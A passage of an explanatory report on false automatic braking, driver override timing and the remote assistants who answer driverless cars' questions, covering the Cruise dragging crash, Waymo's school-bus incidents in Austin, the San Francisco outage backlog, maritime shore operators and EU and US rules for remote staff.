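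Other cases have taken much longer. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in Honda cars since 2022, and in 2024 it widened the investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles. Its 2023 investigation of Freightliner lorries began with 18 complaints and is still open, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Some of the lorries came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose lorry jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after false braking and nearly hit the median. The magazine belongs to a drivers' association that opposes compulsory braking systems on lorries, but the physical concern is sound, because a loaded lorry is harder to keep straight under sudden braking on snow. False braking in those conditions is dangerous even when no vehicle is following.

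Complaints and recalls show that false braking happens, but not how often. Drivers don't report every incident, and some reported incidents may have been correct reactions to a danger the driver hadn't noticed. The public record therefore gives no rate per kilometre to compare with a target like ISO's. The pedestrian studies, by contrast, count the crashes that happened, which would include any that the system failed to prevent. NHTSA's closed investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas suggests that many needless brakings in cars do little harm, but the same can't be assumed of lorries.

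### What an override can undo

Drivers have a chance of correcting false braking because they can feel it and usually see that the road is clear. How much they can correct depends on how quickly they press the accelerator. The figures below are for ISO's example car, which is travelling at 50 km/h when it brakes without cause.

| Time until the driver overrides | Speed by then |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 43 km/h |
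| 1 second | 28 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 12 km/h |
| No override | Stopped after 1.9 seconds |

A driver who overrides false braking within a second prevents the worst of it, but taking 1.5 seconds does little more than keep the vehicle from stopping completely, and the car behind may already be too close to stop in time. Override protects best against long or repeated false braking, such as when a lorry slows to a standstill on a motorway.

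If the system doesn't recognise the child who walks out from behind the parked cars, the driver gets no warning and the car keeps going. The driver has the same 1.6 seconds as a driver without the system, and only those who had already slowed down will stop in time. Nadler and colleagues give a similar example of a van that has stopped just before a pedestrian crossing. An attentive driver will expect someone to step out from behind it, but the sensors can't detect anyone behind the van, so the system gives no alarm.

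Drivers can correct unnecessary braking more easily than a failure to brake, which is a reason to set the braking thresholds lower than engineers would if both errors were equally easy to correct. The thresholds can't be too low, however, because the driver of the car behind can't override the braking. Making the override easier also adds risk, since a driver who panics and presses the wrong pedal could cancel braking that was about to save someone. Requiring the driver to press the accelerator to the floor doesn't fully prevent that.

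A designer can also make the first response milder. Another of ISO's examples limits how long or how hard the car brakes, so that a mistake does less harm. Too strict a limit would waste time in which the car could save a real pedestrian, but the car can start gently and brake fully once the evidence is strong enough. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h could slow at 2.4 metres per second squared, just under the American limit for false braking, while it collects another second of evidence. Its speed would fall to 41 km/h, and its stopping distance would fall from 15 metres to about 11. If the detection turned out to be a shadow, the car behind would be a little over a metre closer.

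## Remote assistants who answer a driverless car's questions

A driver can cancel needless automatic braking, or brake when the system has missed someone. A driverless taxi has nobody at the controls, so its software must deal with every sudden danger alone. Companies employ remote assistants to answer less urgent questions, such as which of two lanes a row of traffic cones is closing.

### From a doubt to an answer

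Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the procedure at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company:

1. When the software can't settle what a scene means, it sends a request, usually with a question, such as which lane the cones close.
2. An assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D image of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
3. The assistant answers, marks a lane as closed or, in the most complicated scenes, proposes a path.
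4. The software compares the reply with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

The software drives throughout, and it may keep going, slow down or stop while it waits for an answer. Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies have described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. According to Waymo's letter, its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, as an extra check, and the software resolves the vast majority before anyone replies. Motional's cars typically stop first and send a proposed plan, which the assistant approves or replaces. If the connection fails, Motional's cars perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, and Waymo's drive on until they find a place to pull over.

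A driver who takes over on a motorway has only seconds to understand the traffic, but a remote assistant helping a stopped car has time to rewind the video and think. Waymo says the average wait for a reply is "a matter of seconds", which is far too long to help avoid a collision but short enough for a question about traffic cones.

Remote assistants also don't have to monitor a car constantly, the task at which Uber's operator in Tempe failed. They receive a car's video along with its question, and watch no particular car. But if most requests come from cars that have already judged the scene correctly, "yes, go ahead" will nearly always be the right answer, and a tired assistant can start approving requests by habit. Working conditions differ between companies. Aurora's assistants, who support driverless lorries, work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every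 75 minutes worked.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver needs an up-to-date picture. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h a car covers about 4 metres in that time.

Of the seven letters, only Tesla's describes remote driving of cars in service. Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

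If remote assistants aren't allowed to drive, someone at the scene may have to move a car that is in the way. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and move it manually, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, doubts that the line between advice and driving is as clear as Waymo presents it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. The software controls the wheel and brakes, but if a car stays stopped until a person sends one word, that person has made the decision that matters.

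### What companies told the Senate

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its assistants work overseas. Senator Edward J. Markey had written to the seven companies the day before. The table combines their letters with delay figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way and excludes the time a person needs to answer.

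| Company | Where assistants sit | One-way delay, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
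| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which the senator's staff call an unprecedented risk. The signal takes a tenth of a second longer from there, which hardly matters when a person needs several seconds to answer, although the staff stress that this is a two-thirds increase. Whether the assistants know local traffic law is a better reason for concern. Waymo says that it trains overseas staff on local road rules, and that only its American team handles collisions and other complex events.

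All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% now. These shares show which problem the software has learned to handle, but not whether the total number of sessions fell.

Waymo's other figures set a rough upper limit on how often assistants reply. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drive over four million miles a week, so each assistant on duty covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. Assuming a reply takes half a minute, an assistant working without a pause could send 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be much lower, since demand rises at busy hours and some of the 70 do other work. But with an average of ten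 miles driven per ride, the published numbers fit both one reply per ride and one per hundred rides, which would be very different degrees of autonomy.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her along the street. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) takes the sequence of events from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

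| Time | On the street | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman is on a crossing, in the path of a Nissan in the next lane | Predicts paths that could bring her and the Nissan together, but doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Loses track of her about a second later, then classifies her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Lets the speed rise slightly, though braking at once would have avoided her |
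| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h | Registers an impact from the side |
| 1.8 | The car stops with her underneath and moves off 0.05 seconds later | Begins to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and sound | Still pulling over |
| 5.8 | A wheel has been slipping against her legs | Registers reduced control and slows to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on | |

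The software lost track of a pedestrian who had just been in a collision beside the car, and it mistook the car's own collision with her for a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible minimum risk manoeuvre after a side impact because it clears the lane. With a person under the car it was dangerous, and the car could have continued for up to 30 metres if the wheel hadn't slipped. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

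The software had registered a definite answer, so doubt could not trigger a request for help. Silent misses escape such requests in the same way. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving again. A collision would trigger that rule, however confident the software was. The assistants connected within five seconds, so if the car had stayed put, a person would have been looking through its cameras almost at once.

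The law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, quotes notes from interviews with the assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, about a week after the collision. One assistant had seen "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the team seems to have known of the dragging almost immediately. The notes support a slightly weaker conclusion, because neither remark mentions a person under the moving car, and the law firm was never able to interview either assistant.

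Other notes, from Cruise's preparation for a meeting with NHTSA, give the different explanation that remote assistance had described the event as a "minor collision", for which the design allowed a pullover. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline, in which the car moved off before anyone had connected.

Whatever the assistants knew didn't reach the people who needed it. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues. But Cruise staff kept telling reporters into that afternoon that the car had stopped immediately. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that keeps them stationary in similar cases.

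In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a student with its front right corner while braking from 27 km/h. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, a remote assistant called the emergency number, and the assistant later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries and had walked away from the car. Stopping, calling for help and then moving the car is roughly the order Koopman recommends. However, Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" an assistant's confirmation, which is safe only if the software can tell that nobody is under the car.

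### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. By the time Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, its cars had broken this rule at least 19 times in Austin since the school year began, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software on 3,067 vehicles. A month later, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and a remote assistant told it to continue.

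The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, and its account doesn't include what the assistant could see.

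The assistant may have made the mistake because of a narrow or poor view of the bus, haste, or a misunderstanding of "active signals." Distance had little to do with it, since the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's signal delay is about 0.15 seconds. An outdated image is also an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved.

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his staff think this case casts doubt on that. The assurance is sound when the car's sensors can detect the danger. If an assistant draws a path that a cyclist is about to enter, for example, the sensors can detect the cyclist, and Waymo has a video of a car waiting for this reason. But when the question is whether the bus is loading, the car asks because its evidence is uncertain, so it has nothing more reliable to check the reply against.

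The software can still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that it had put the probability of an active school bus at 90%, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The odds before the reply are 9 to 1 that the bus is active. A "No" is 49 times as likely if the bus isn't active as if it is, so the odds become 9 to 49. That leaves a 16% chance that children are boarding, which is far too high for the car to drive past. A second "No" from someone who judged independently would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, but the car would have to wait a few more seconds. Two people looking at the same blurred video wouldn't be fully independent, so the real reduction would be smaller.

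Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### When every car asks at once

One assistant can serve 43 cars because the cars normally need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

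A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose 40 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 80 in all. At 75 requests a minute, the queue stays short. At 100, it grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait two and a half minutes. The problem is worse on narrow streets, where a waiting car can block others.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. The company is in effect moving a threshold, as a bus supplier does when drivers complain of false alarms, and this also means fewer human checks at dark junctions. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Zoox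 says it guards against such a failure by monitoring how busy its assistants are, and that it can take cars out of service or bring in more staff.

The outage also weakens the idea that a stopped car can just wait. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition. He would then class it as Level 3, because it depends on a person to get it out of that situation. The problem is more urgent on a motorway, and Aurora's lorries are meant to pull off the road if no assistant responds.

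### Operators on shore

Shipping companies want one person on shore to supervise several vessels, and maritime researchers have measured operators' performance more openly than the robotaxi companies have. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In a controlled study, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and how well they took over depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. An experiment on inland vessels suggests that takeovers last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. The review found no convincing demonstration of one operator handling many vessels in realistic conditions.

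These operators monitor their vessels and take over the steering, which is much harder than answering a question about a parked van. The results are therefore a warning about remote driving and about emergencies that a one-word answer can't resolve, but they don't show that 43 cars are too many for one assistant.

The draft international code for autonomous ships requires a vessel that leaves its operating conditions to enter a fallback state, notify the operator and accept an override at any time. Christensen and colleagues built a system to cover the time before the operator responds. When a fast monitor flags an unusual scene, a vision-language model picks one cautious movement from a set that avoids obstacles, or holds the vessel in place, until the operator moves a joystick. The model is meant for hazards where the safe response depends on what the object is. For example, ordinary avoidance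 software can steer around a burning boat, but it would not keep further away from it than from any other boat.

On 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched people's judgements better than simple rules based on distance and direction did, and kept the vessel further from fires. Versions that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the slower versions' understanding. The team also ran the whole chain once on the water and tried the handover display in a small study. These tests show that the arrangement can work, but not how often the model would choose badly. The approach is appealing for road vehicles because the model chooses a fallback to suit the scene, whereas Cruise's software applied a standard pullover.

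### Rules for remote staff

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles draw the line between advice and driving in law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended since, a "remote intervention operator" may do the following, provided it is safe:

- switch the automated driving system on or off, or ask it to make a minimum risk manoeuvre
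- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still
- after such a stop, ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h
- change the route or stops, and help passengers.

The operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. Tesla's direct control at 16 km/h would break this rule, while the exchange in Austin would comply, since the car was stationary when the assistant confirmed that it could go. The manufacturer must also tell the approval authority what triggers a request to the operator. The authority could then ask whether a collision triggers a request, which is the question the Cruise case raises.

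The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). On 31 March 2026, the office asked NHTSA to investigate and announced a bill covering assistants' location and qualifications, signal delay and reporting. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that a separate proposal, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers of driverless lorries to be in the United States or its territories. The school-bus assistant in Michigan would have met that requirement.

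Markey's earlier AV Safety Data Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would require companies to report miles driven and unplanned stoppages. Stoppages per mile would be the closest thing yet to a public measure of how often the cars need help, but it wouldn't count a car that sends its question while still moving and gets a wrong answer.
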